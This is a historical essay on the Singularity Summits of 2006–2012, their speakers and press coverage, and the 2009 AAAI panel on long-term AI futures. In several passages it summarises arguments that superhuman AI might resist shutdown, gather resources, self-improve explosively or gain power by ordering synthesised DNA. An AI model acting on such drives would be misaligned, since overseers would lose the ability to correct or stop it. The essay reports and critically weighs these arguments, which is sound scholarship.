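Several talks are hard to classify. Omohundro argued in 2007 that self-improving machines would protect themselves and acquire resources, which is a claim about risk, but he called his talk "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence". Ben Goertzel, the Institute's director of research, promised a "positive Singularity" in 2007 and "beneficial" general intelligence in 2009. Anna Salamon, a research fellow there, spoke in 2009 on "Shaping the intelligence explosion". Four other talks had titles that suggest possible trouble: Peterson's on getting humanity through the singularity, J. Storrs Hall's on revising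 Asimov's laws of robotics, Charles Harper's on the "Dilemma of Power" and the novelist David Brin's on people who want to make gods.

Adding all eight would raise the total to 13 of 112, still under one in eight. The figure for 2008 would stay at zero unless it included Marshall Brain's "Robotics and structural unemployment", which concerns job loss rather than catastrophe. A title can also mislead in the other direction. Cory Doctorow's "Singularity or Dark Age?" sounds like a warning about machines, but his own announcement of the talk on Boing Boing gives the rest of the title as "How the copyright wars threaten technological progress".

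Who gave the talks matters more than the exact total. Yudkowsky gave three of the five qualifying talks, and people with a post at the Institute or on its advisory board gave four of the eight doubtful ones. The Institute therefore left most of the explicit discussion of danger to its own staff and advisers, while most of the invited scientists spoke about their own fields.

Forecasting fell from six of the 30 titles in 2006 and 2007 to none of the 43 in 2010 and 2011, while brains and longevity rose from none to 15. For the 2009 meeting, the Singularity Institute (2009) advertised experts on "forecasting, venture capital, emerging technologies, consciousness and life extension", a list that omitted AI. Kurzweil gave the 2009 talk called "Critics of the singularity".

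One explanation for the drift is that the organisers played down the danger to look respectable. A simpler one is that the few people working on AI risk couldn't fill a two-day event with about 25 speakers. Invited speakers also tend to reuse material they already have. In The New Atlantis, an attendee complained that many speakers in 2009 had reused talks from elsewhere and added a link to the singularity. The two explanations could both be true, and the titles alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

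The index stops before the 2012 Summit. MIRI's archive lists fifteen individual speakers for that event, not counting the opening remarks and a session for young people on Thiel's fellowships. Four of them had a clear interest in AI risk: Jaan Tallinn, Vinge, Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute. The others included the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman, the animal scientist Temple Grandin and the science writer Carl Zimmer. Michael Anissimov, one of the organisers, told io9 (2012) that they had made an extra effort to find speakers from many disciplines. This was the last Summit under the Institute, which sold the event soon afterwards.

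### The missing case for regulation

Three days before the first Summit, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin wrote in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that he had read the speakers' statements on the event's website and found nobody likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He said the Summit should include someone who thought regulation was needed, though he was not trying to persuade anyone that it was. His "obvious choice" was James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

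Hibbard discussed the speakers who came closest to advocating AI regulation. Bostrom had written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology but, as far as Hibbard knew, never about regulating AI. Kurzweil favoured regulating both but doubted that any purely technical strategy could contain a greater intelligence. Yudkowsky saw the danger of AI clearly but had only "contempt" for regulation. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies, which Hibbard considered shameful and politically impossible.

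The programme thus included McKibben, who opposed the whole enterprise and appeared from Maine on a life-size 3D display, but no moderate who favoured licensing or inspecting AI. Extro's organisers had drawn a similar line in 2001, when they treated restraints on research as the enemy's position. McKibben's invitation shows that the Summit was more open. But choosing him risked leading the audience to conclude that the only alternative to building AI was to ban it.

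Hughes (2006), replying the same day in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, agreed that the regulatory approach had received "too little attention". Someone else in the discussion had suggested Hibbard as a speaker, and Hughes added Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. Hughes thought moderate rules would prevent calls for a complete ban. When another correspondent suggested sending in questions, Hibbard submitted two. In one, *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute intended to build AI first and let it take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce a friendly design without government action.

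Hughes spoke the following year. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he proposed licences for dangerous machine capabilities and government control of the most dangerous ones. He saw regulation as a way for the movement to become respectable, and told the audience that he wanted to help transhumanists "come in from the cold, from the futurist fringes" and influence public policy.

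The exchange does not prove that Hibbard's complaint led to Hughes's invitation. Hughes might have been invited anyway, since he was a prominent transhumanist and the 2007 programme had 19 talks to fill, up from 11 the year before. His talk did not make government regulation an established subject at the summit. The view that governments should restrict advanced AI got only one clear hearing from 2006 to 2012, and no talk title in those years, including Hughes's, mentions government or regulation.

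### Scientists who came without endorsing

For the Institute, the Summit's most useful guests were established AI researchers who had no connection to the Institute. Sebastian Thrun spoke in 2006 as director of the Stanford AI Laboratory. A year earlier his team had won a desert race for driverless cars organised by DARPA, the US military research agency. He mostly described the winning car, Stanley, so his talk did not commit him to any view about superintelligence. *Is the singularity near?*, written by an attendee, reports that he "had little to say about the Singularity per se" and offered the car as an example of the current state of the art.

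Rodney Brooks, an MIT robotics professor and co-founder of iRobot, opened the 2007 meeting by distancing himself from the Singularity Institute. The blogger goatchurch (2007), in *The Panasonic Professor*, transcribed his first words as "I haven't been involved in the Singularity Institute before". Brooks said he had therefore looked up what the Institute meant by the singularity. He accepted that artificial general intelligence would come, and pointed out that he had said "when", not "if". But he expected the world and its people to have changed gradually by then, and he called his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". The report by Lamis (2007), *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, is largely about iRobot's products, MIT's robots and the need for machines to support ageing populations.

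Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the leading AI textbook, spoke on the second day. To test whether a breakthrough was near, he had searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the phrase "unlike previous". He found claims of novelty repeating since 1968 with no visible change, according to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007). He concluded that the field was not about to discover something major, and he clearly expected steady progress without a sudden break. The search was weak evidence, because authors say their work is new whether or not the field is doing well.

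Brooks and Norvig accepted that machines would become much more capable but disputed the idea of an abrupt singularity. Neither was there to support the claim that a superhuman system with the wrong goals could end humanity, though their presence suggested that the question was worth eminent researchers' time.

The publicity repeated that suggestion but left out the disagreement. Emerson's 2007 release listed Brooks and Norvig first among the speakers, ahead of everyone who worked on AI risk, and Abate's preview article also listed them first. Five years later, The Kurzweil Library still listed Norvig, Thrun and Brooks as past speakers, giving their job titles but not what they had said. An anonymous reader of a blog that reposted Abate's article commented that Norvig's taking the subject seriously might be "some reason for concern", which is the conclusion an organiser would have wanted.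 The comment shows how a speaker's reputation could lend credibility to a claim, but it is only one person's reaction, and that person may have read only the list of names.

The prospective donor who studied the tax filings thought this effect was the Summit's main value. The donor argued that favourable coverage would make the ideas more legitimate, and that experts who feared "social condemnation" would then be more willing to research them. The donor had already decided to give money when making this prediction, and the filings contain no evidence for it.

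Karnofsky told the Institute's staff in 2011 that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including the view that unfriendly AI was an existential risk. But he observed that few of the many impressive people "loosely connected" with the Institute, for example by speaking at the Summit, endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff replied that some quite impressive people did endorse the Institute. The two biggest names they offered were Thiel and Tallinn, both technology entrepreneurs who gave it money.

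## How AI risk was presented on stage and how audiences and reporters heard it

Yudkowsky spoke directly after Brooks on the first day of the 2007 Summit. He used his talk to explain the word "singularity" in the conference's name, which he thought people were using for three different ideas. In a post on the Institute's blog that month, Yudkowsky (2007) called these ideas schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

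| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what a superhuman one will do, so the future after its creation is unpredictable | Vinge |
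| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and machines race to superintelligence | Good and Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims of the three Singularity schools support each other, while their strong claims tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event horizon school holds that nobody can describe that year, and the intelligence explosion school holds that progress would have outpaced Moore's law because machines would be doing the research at machine speed. Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when people mashed the schools into "Singularity paste". He was more annoyed by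 people who missed all three ideas and dismissed the subject as "geek religion".

### Arguing for danger without a date

Separating the schools let Yudkowsky argue that an intelligence explosion was possible without defending Kurzweil's date of 2045. Kurzweil's forecast depended on chips improving on schedule, but Good's argument did not.

The explosion depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to more than one other of similar size, the process grows until it meets a physical limit. If each leads on average to only half of another, the process fades out after a total gain of twice the first step. He gave no evidence that any real machine would meet the condition for an explosion.

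An intelligence explosion would not necessarily end badly, and Yudkowsky argued for the danger separately, in a five-minute talk he wrote for a small conference in 2007. He reasoned that all human beings share the same basic brain design, so they fill one small dot in the space of possible minds, and "AI" covers everything outside the dot. It therefore makes no sense to ask what AIs in general would do, since an AI might heal the sick or wipe out the human species depending on its makeup. This is a good reason not to assume that a machine will share human values, but it doesn't show how often its builders would get the values wrong.

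Yudkowsky's short talk gave no date more exact than "the next few decades". It needed at least a rough date because he called the subject probably the most important in the world and asked for help with it. He also relied on Drexler's nanotechnology, with an example in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order, and has molecular machinery a few days later. Listeners who had sided with the chemists against Drexler could have stopped listening at that point, although the danger does not depend on an AI gaining power that way.

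A year earlier, Bostrom had avoided the forecasts in another way. According to the transcript in IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he spent most of his 2006 talk on existential risks in general. He sorted risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how probably. He listed "badly programmed superintelligence" second among sudden disasters, after nanotechnological weapons. He said that such a disaster was easier to picture if AI took off very rapidly, but that a slower take-off could also be dangerous. His argument therefore didn't depend on a date or an intelligence explosion.

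Bostrom argued that even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of losing humanity's whole future would deserve concern. He cited much higher estimates: 50 per cent over a century from Rees, 30 per cent over five centuries from the philosopher John Leslie, and 25 per cent from himself. He admitted that all of them were "really grabbed from a hat" to some extent, and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. Rees was a respected source, although he had been scathing about Kurzweil, the Summit's lead speaker, in the book that contained his estimate.

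To explain why people neglect such risks, Bostrom described an experiment in which people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The result suggests that concern doesn't grow with the number of victims, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. Putting AI in a long list of risks also had a drawback, because the list included pandemics and asteroids, which scientists already studied, but also hostile extraterrestrials and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone might shut down. Bostrom conceded that it "might seem weird" to list such risks beside nuclear war.

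One listener, the macroeconomics blogger Dick Lepre, complained on Daily Kos about the "reactionary attitude" of many speakers at the 2006 Summit and suspected "luddite technophobia". His complaint suggests that the talks contained more warnings than their titles did, since only one of the eleven titles mentioned danger. He may have been thinking partly of McKibben, who wanted to stop the technologies altogether.

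### Objections from other speakers

Hofstadter called his 2006 talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". An attendee wrote in *Is the singularity near?* that his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The attendee agreed, and could not yet see much "science" in the ideas. Hofstadter had more reason than most doubters to want scientists to examine them, because he thought the stakes were high. If Kurzweil's ideas came true, he said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, "it certainly would spell the end of human life". Kurzweil gave a short follow-up talk at the 2006 meeting, but no speech could have met Hofstadter's request for technical work that critics had time to check.

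Norvig questioned whether progress was accelerating at all. Bailey reported in 2007 that Norvig told the audience the world economy had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, and that average life expectancy showed no acceleration either. But Norvig also gave an example of technology exceeding expectations. In an Arthur C. Clarke novel set 1,500 years in the future, starships could store only a few billion pages, and only one person at a time could search them. Google had far surpassed that within about twenty years of the book's publication.

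Kurzweil replied that he was mostly talking about information technology, and that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. Bailey thought this was an excellent point. An Apple II computer with 48 kilobytes of memory cost about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a far more capable iMac cost $1,149. But if statisticians miss the same amount of improvement every year, true growth is higher than reported but still steady. Kurzweil's argument required the missed amount to increase over time. His focus on information technology also left Norvig's life expectancy figures unanswered.

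Norvig's figures are much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because they come from a century in which people did all the research. A later Open Philanthropy report on economic growth made the similar point that growth had sped up greatly over the whole of history, so 120 years of steady growth could not rule out another acceleration. It also listed the objection that growth of 30 per cent a year would be far outside anything yet observed.

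Norvig's second argument was against the idea that artificial general intelligence would arrive suddenly. According to *Google and Continuous Improvement*, he compared it with two fields he had invented, "Artificial General Space Exploration" and "Artificial General Materials Science". He expected no sudden breakthrough in any of the three, but thought people would one day look back and notice how much had changed.

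In a related argument, Brooks said that the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in 1783 could not have foreseen aircraft noise or crowded skies, because too much else had to change first. Hollywood, he said, takes the present world and adds one new thing. According to goatchurch, Brooks expected that people might have brain implants by the time general AI appeared, so there might be no clear line between "us" and "them". In *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, Corwin (2007) reported that Brooks thought an accidental AI was about as likely as accidentally building a 747 in the back yard.

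The comparison with a 747 is a good argument against the film plot in which a computer network wakes up by itself, but Yudkowsky was worried about people who build a self-improving machine on purpose. In his talk, which came next, he took the opposite view of speed, expecting progress to run at the pace of transistors once machines took over from human brains. Brooks had given a good reason to distrust detailed pictures of the future, but neither man had evidence about how quickly a machine could improve itself.

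Brooks was more definite about weapons. After the talk, an audience member asked whether building AI into robots for the US government could lead to a nightmare. Brooks answered that military funding had been a problem for scientists since Leonardo da Vinci and was not specific to AI. goatchurch considered this an evasion. But Brooks also said it was time for the Geneva Conventions to cover robots with "independent targeting authority". He wanted the law to address this nearer harm, but made no such proposal for advanced AI in general.

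In 2008 the organisers put Kurzweil in a debate with John Horgan, who had written for a special report on the singularity by IEEE, the engineers' society. Wood (2008) reported in *The Singularity will go mainstream* that Horgan listed fields in which progress had been flat, including nuclear fusion, gene therapy, the treatment of mental illness and the "war on cancer". Horgan also accused believers of using rhetoric better suited to religion than to science, at a time when science needed public support.

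Kurzweil agreed that not every technology grows exponentially. He said that fields do once they become information sciences, and that medicine was now becoming one. This reply is weak without a separate test of when a field has become an information science, because a believer can explain any field that isn't growing exponentially by saying that it has not yet become one.

Earlier that day, Vinge had told the same audience that he still expected the singularity by 2030, barring major disasters. He also said that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed" and recommended planning with scenarios. Kurzweil then showed trend lines updated from 2002 to 2007. Yudkowsky had described this conflict between strong claims a year before, but Wood praised Kurzweil's talk and reported Vinge's without mentioning any disagreement.

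In 2009, Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, expected AI to emerge from a search through possible computer programs, according to a report by Stuart Fox of *Popular Science* that is abridged on Andy Ross's page *Singularity Summit 2009*. Wolfram was not worried that it would immediately threaten humanity, because such a program would exist only to find new knowledge.

Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute had already given a possible answer in that year's opening talk. According to the transcript, she argued that few goals are best served by leaving the world exactly as it is, so a more intelligent agent will find more ways to rearrange it. A program whose only goal was to gain knowledge could therefore still compete with people for resources. Fox also reported her argument, but suggested that fear of extermination "just reflects our own inability to imagine" a mind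 without aggression. His suggestion doesn't answer Salamon's argument, which doesn't depend on aggression.

The biologist Dennis Bray objected in 2010 that living cells can take on an enormous number of states, which makes them very hard to reproduce in electronics. Kurzweil usually answered such critics by saying that they underestimated "the power of exponential growth", as he told Lev Grossman of TIME (2011). Bray's point counts mainly against forecasts that rely on copying the brain, because an engineer might build a dangerous machine on different principles.

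Most of these speakers argued with Kurzweil about how fast technology was advancing. Audiences seldom heard a scientist test the claim that a superhuman system with the wrong goals could end humanity.

### What the press reported

The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s 2006 preview, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, introduced the singularity without a date and described a machine that rapidly improves its own programming and becomes too powerful to predict. In it, Yudkowsky warned that this could be "very, very bad if we get it wrong". In the newspaper's 2007 preview, Abate put the event "decades away" and asked whether it would bring the kindly Commander Data of *Star Trek* or a mob of killer machines from another film.

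Bailey's 2007 report in *Reason* was the most complete, with all six of the main claims attributed to different speakers. He explained the intelligence explosion, Omohundro's argument about machines that protect themselves and acquire resources, and the possibility that an AI would turn the Earth into computing material. He also covered the Storm worm, a malicious program that had infected millions of computers, and Hughes's proposal that only governments should own dangerous AIs. Bailey doubted that governments could be trusted or that anyone could stop secret work, and he ended by hoping that the Institute would build a friendly AI first.

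Far more people probably read the Associated Press report. The reporter mentioned Yudkowsky's fear that a brilliant inventor would create a self-improving but amoral AI that turned hostile, and quoted him as saying that uncertainty about timing was "no excuse for closing your eyes". But the reporter gave Kurzweil's date for the singularity as 2029, which was his date for human-level AI. He put the singularity at 2045. The reporter also quoted Brooks's remark that "we and our world won't be us anymore" but left out his argument that the change would be gradual.

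Editors then chose different headlines for the same text. AP ran it as *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007), China Daily as *Fear the machine* (2007), and Fox News as *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans*. Someone who saw only the Fox headline would have thought scientists were alarmed, though Brooks and Norvig had both played down the idea of a sudden break.

By 2009 reporters were writing more about Kurzweil himself. Myers (2009) called him the singularity's "main man" in the *Forbes* article *Machine Intelligence* and listed him among the "tech soothsayers". The article's only mention of the danger was a remark by Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, that people after the singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today.

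Myers quoted a sceptic, Ariel Rabkin, a third-year doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended. Rabkin said nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity: "We don't think about it." One student's experience is weak evidence about the profession, and its main society had held a panel on long-term AI futures eight months earlier.

Other reporters preferred the philosopher David Chalmers. The New Atlantis (2009) described Kurzweil's remarks as rambling and compared the scene to a king coming down after the play to give judgment. Its blogger had earlier called Chalmers's talk by far the best of the day. National Review called Kurzweil the "star performer" but credited Chalmers with good sense.

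The science writer Carl Zimmer began an article for Scientific American by assuring readers that Chalmers "was not, in fact, insane", and then listed his university posts. Zimmer evidently expected readers to need the reassurance. The organisers wanted an eminent speaker to provide something close to this reassurance, though Chalmers's posts were better evidence that he was sane than that his conclusions were right.

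*Time* brought the subject to a mass readership in February 2011. Grossman wrote that the singularity was "not a fringe idea" and called it a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth, but he also described the 2010 Summit as "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". He quoted Good's 1965 argument but left out its final condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He mentioned annihilation as one possible outcome and friendly AI as one of the Institute's aims. Nearly all the rest of the article was about Kurzweil's life, graphs and hope of living for ever, and Grossman never named Yudkowsky. Kurzweil rejected a ban on the technologies, saying it would need a totalitarian system, and nobody in the article argued for milder regulation.

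In the comparison of accounts below, "drives" means the claim that machines will resist shutdown and gather resources, and "wrong goals" means the claim that a superhuman system could end humanity.

| Account | Claims reported | Main authority | Religious language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Genetics and Society, *Chronicle* preview, 2006 | Explosion; wrong goals in outline | Yudkowsky | None in the opening |
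| Daily Kos, 2006 | Date; dangers, mostly to dismiss them | Kurzweil | None |
| Bailey, 2007 | All six | Several speakers | None |
| Fox News, AP report, 2007 | Date, explosion, wrong goals | Yudkowsky and Kurzweil | Critics' "techno-salvation" and "nerdocalypse" |
| Corwin, 2007 | Explosion; danger in outline | Brooks and Yudkowsky | None |
| Wood, 2008 | Date, job loss | Kurzweil and Vinge | Horgan's charge, reported |
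| *Singularity Summit 2009*, *Popular Science* report | Date, explosion, drives, wrong goals | Kurzweil; Salamon on danger | "Prophet", "disciples", "the faithful" |
| Myers, *Forbes*, 2009 | Date; danger hinted at | Kurzweil | "Soothsayers", "prophets", "cargo-cult enthusiasm" |
| The New Atlantis, first day of 2009 | Exponential growth, in passing | Chalmers | Comparison with the Rapture, in the comments |
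| TIME, 2011 | Date, explosion, wrong goals; restriction, as a mistake | Kurzweil | The Rapture, attributed to critics |

### Attendees and the look of a serious event

Several bloggers were struck by how academic the Summits seemed. Before the 2006 meeting, the science fiction fan nemorathwald (2006) wrote in *The Singularity Summit* that the programme had the most exciting line-up of guests of honour ever. The fan then corrected this, because the Summit was an academic conference, and guessed that many of the speakers would not want to be seen at a science fiction event. Corwin also found that the 2007 Summit felt "academic".

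*Robots Are Going To Take Over the World* (2007), a blog post, describes the speakers as "surprisingly grounded." The blogger had expected enthusiasts with theories out of *The Matrix*, but the speakers talked about their current work as engineers and philosophers. The blogger's example was Brooks, who doubted that the singularity would happen suddenly. Although Brooks impressed the blogger, the post opens by predicting that machines would overtake people between 2020 and 2030.

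Wood left the 2008 meeting convinced that "singularity" would soon be a normal heading in business plans. He called whether it would actually happen "a slightly different question", a distinction between respectability and truth that few attendees made so plainly. He based his prediction mostly on the speakers, such as an Intel executive who expected Moore's law to last until at least 2020 and an IBM manager who hoped to simulate a whole human brain by 2018. The columnist Sonia Arrison concluded more cautiously from the same two men's forecasts that a computer that could save or threaten humanity was still a long way off, but that it did no harm to start thinking about it.

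### The comparison with religion

Religious language appears in most of the later accounts, usually to describe Kurzweil, his audience or the hope of immortality. *Popular Mechanics*, in an article also abridged on Ross's page, called the singularity a "techno-futurist rapture". When a reader of *The New Atlantis* made the same comparison, the magazine's blogger replied that transhumanists differed in wanting to bring about the Rapture themselves. Grossman wrote that in Kurzweil's future death "loses its sting", an echo of St Paul.

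The argument about machine goals attracted some of this language too, though less. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan introduced Yudkowsky as an example of a smart person with preposterous beliefs. His other example was the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

Scholars who studied these circles at length disagree about the comparison with religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a perfected world replaces a troubled one and people receive new bodies. He thought such promises also helped robotics win prestige and money. The anthropologist Abou Farman, in *On Not Dying* (2020), studied cryonicists and others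 who hope to defeat death, and treated their project as a product of secular thought. The journalist Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine* (2017) is reportage and makes no such academic argument. He met people who hoped technology would save them from death and others who feared that AI would kill everyone.

None of these books surveys what Summit audiences believed. Geraci's pattern fits Kurzweil's promises well but human extinction less well, since nobody receives a new body. The sense of mission is still somewhat similar. On a 2009 panel reported by The New Atlantis, Yudkowsky said that once he saw the problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". People can feel a sense of mission about a real danger or an imaginary one, so the resemblance doesn't show whether the danger exists.

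### Did readers learn about the three schools?

In 2007, Bailey named all three schools, matched them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, and quoted Yudkowsky as saying that "they support each other". He left out the conflict between the schools' strong claims, which separated Yudkowsky from Kurzweil.

Corwin reported that the schools could contradict each other, but she described the first as "linear" futurism, whereas Yudkowsky had said that people's intuitions are linear and that change is not. Even so, the talk seems to have had the effect he would have wanted. She thought it absurd to forecast the future from a graph, found the intelligence explosion the most compelling of the three ideas, and saw nothing wrong with a few people studying it.

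The distinction did not last in the press. In 2009 Bailey wrote in Reason that self-improving AIs would speed up technological change so radically that nobody could describe the future afterwards. That sentence combines all three schools, which Bailey had carefully separated two years earlier. Grossman told the story of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil as the history of a single idea. He noticed that Kurzweil was "teeming with theories" about a future that was unknowable by definition, but he treated this as a trait of Kurzweil's. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* summarised Grossman's article by picking out the five most extreme predictions, and warned that our species might become obsolete by 2045.

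The organisers' 2006 programme defined the singularity as an "event horizon", which is Vinge's version. *Singing the Singularity* (Treder, 2009) reports that they were still using the phrase three years later. The press release that Yudkowsky circulated in 2006 quoted Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and the 2040s. A reporter working from this material had no reason to suspect that the Institute's main researcher thought the dates were irrelevant.

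People already interested in AI risk kept distinguishing the three schools, and the community wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI risk research, still lists them. General readers could learn about the danger without knowing the distinction. In the 2009 article, Bailey conflated the schools but still explained Salamon's argument that machines more intelligent than people might get rid of us because our matter was not arranged to suit their goals.

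## How the AI profession judged the same claims in 2009

By 2008 the singularity had such a large public following that Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the AAAI, thought AI researchers had to respond. In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009), he cited "the rising voice of the technorati" and said that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement". He also compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, as Rees had done six years earlier. He commissioned the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

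According to the terms of reference on AAAI's website, the panel was to review and respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. Its reading included Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity. The futurists had therefore already got their claims onto the agenda of AI's main professional society.

### Members and absentees

The panel had 25 members, including the two chairs, and three subgroups. David McAllester, who ran a computer science institute in Chicago, led the subgroup on the pace of AI and concerns about control. Milind Tambe led the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the members met in private at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant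 DNA, which is made by splicing together genes from different organisms.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described the panel's members as leading AI researchers. Kurzweil, Vinge, Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not listed as members. The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, who had written a book on moral decision-making by machines, found it interesting that "no members of the machine ethics community" had attended (*More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009).

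One member, Sebastian Thrun, had spoken at the first Singularity Summit in 2006, but mostly about his driverless car, so he was not a substitute for someone who would argue that superhuman machines were dangerous. A professional society can reasonably ask its own members for their opinion, and inviting Kurzweil might have led to another debate about his graphs. Still, nobody on the panel was known for defending the claims under review.

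### The interim report, claim by claim

Six members presented the panel's work on 15 July 2009 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main research meetings. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists Tambe and Waltz among the speakers but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with the most contested claims. Horvitz and Selman published an interim report in August. The table compares that report with the six claims.

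| Claim | Position in the interim report | Argument given |
|---|---|---|
| A singularity will come by a forecastable date | "Overall skepticism" about a coming singularity | None directly, though the chairs call AI's progress "somewhat disappointing" |
| An intelligence explosion is possible | Overall scepticism about the prospect; some members wanted a better definition | None |
| Machines will resist shutdown and gather resources | Not discussed | – |
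| A superhuman system with the wrong goals could end humanity | Covered only by scepticism about "large-scale loss of control" | None |
| Nearer harms deserve study | Accepted, with several research topics | Examples of how the harms could arise |
| Governments should restrict advanced AI | No proposal | – |

The chairs wrote more about who held the radical views than about what was wrong with them. They wrote that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes" and overlook more ordinary problems. They cited Kurzweil for the utopian outcomes and "popular novels and movies" for the catastrophic ones. Members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the chairs did not describe any of its arguments. The interim report did not mention that anyone had argued, outside fiction, that the danger was real.

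This is close to what Gieryn called boundary-work, since it separates scientists from non-scientists by their habits of thought. As in his phrenology case, the experts rejected a claim but took up a closely related problem. Right after stating their scepticism, Horvitz and Selman reported a shared sense that researchers should find ways of "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" to minimise unexpected outcomes. Computer scientists had long worked on verifying programs, so the request doesn't prove that the panel borrowed anything from Friendly AI. But it meant a researcher could study how to keep a machine's behaviour within limits without mentioning superintelligence.

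McAllester's subgroup also suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort". Yet some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its kinds, and the chairs expected such work to improve understanding of how likely an explosion was. If the likelihood still needed technical study, it was too early to reassure the public that it was low. Experts could reasonably decline to endorse a vague prediction until the people making it supplied the details, but they needed stronger grounds to tell the public that it was unlikely to come true.

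The panel was more willing to act on nearer-term harms, even those that had not happened yet. The chairs knew of no criminals or hostile governments using AI to learn about people over long periods and then attack them in secret, but they still recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Malicious software already existed, so this threat was less speculative than a machine that redesigned itself, but the panel had still accepted that researchers could work on a danger before anyone had observed it.

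The interim report also covered privacy, machines that explain their reasoning, legal liability for autonomous systems, and robots that appear to have feelings. It did not mention job loss, although *The New York Times* reported that members had discussed it. The newspaper's article opened with a debate over limits on research and reported a suggestion that some work might take place in a high-security laboratory. The interim report mentioned neither idea. The chairs pointed out that the biologists of 1975 had met after a moratorium, during a burst of rapid discoveries, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

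### Reasons for the scepticism

Campbell (2009), a journalist who covered the July presentation, gave a fuller account of the reasoning in *Smart machines*, an article for *New Scientist*. Campbell reported that the members all agreed human-level AI was possible in principle, and that their estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. The shortest estimate gives 2029, the same date as Kurzweil's.

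Most members accepted an intelligence explosion was possible in theory but doubted one would happen in the foreseeable future, because no current project seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University added that much AI research aimed to build "idiot-savants", systems good at one narrow task, and thought that "perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries".

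These are fair reasons to expect no explosion within a few years. They give little guidance about the following century, because the members' estimates of when human-level AI would arrive differed by up to 980 years. The August report also left out the words "in the foreseeable future", which turned a judgement about existing projects into a general statement that radical outcomes were unlikely.

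Even McAllester, who led the relevant subgroup, did not fully share the published view. In July 2009 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported on his blog that McAllester expected a singularity to happen eventually, and possibly within a couple of decades. In McAllester's account, people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and later a computer would improve itself repeatedly in an "AI chain reaction". Fortnow disagreed because he believed no machine could achieve human self-awareness and reasoning.

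After the interim report came out, a reader emailed McAllester to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing the rationale with the public. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought a chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed". He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." He gave no argument for the low likelihood and had little reason to, since he did not hold that view.

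McAllester's reply is good evidence that the report concealed real disagreement, but not that most members privately agreed with him. Horvitz also told an interviewer that he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity, though he doubted that his virtual receptionists could take over the world and compared that to a kite evolving into a 747 by itself. McAllester's case also shows that a senior researcher could hold the second claim openly and still lead a subgroup of the profession's official panel, though a doctoral student might have found it riskier to hold that view openly.

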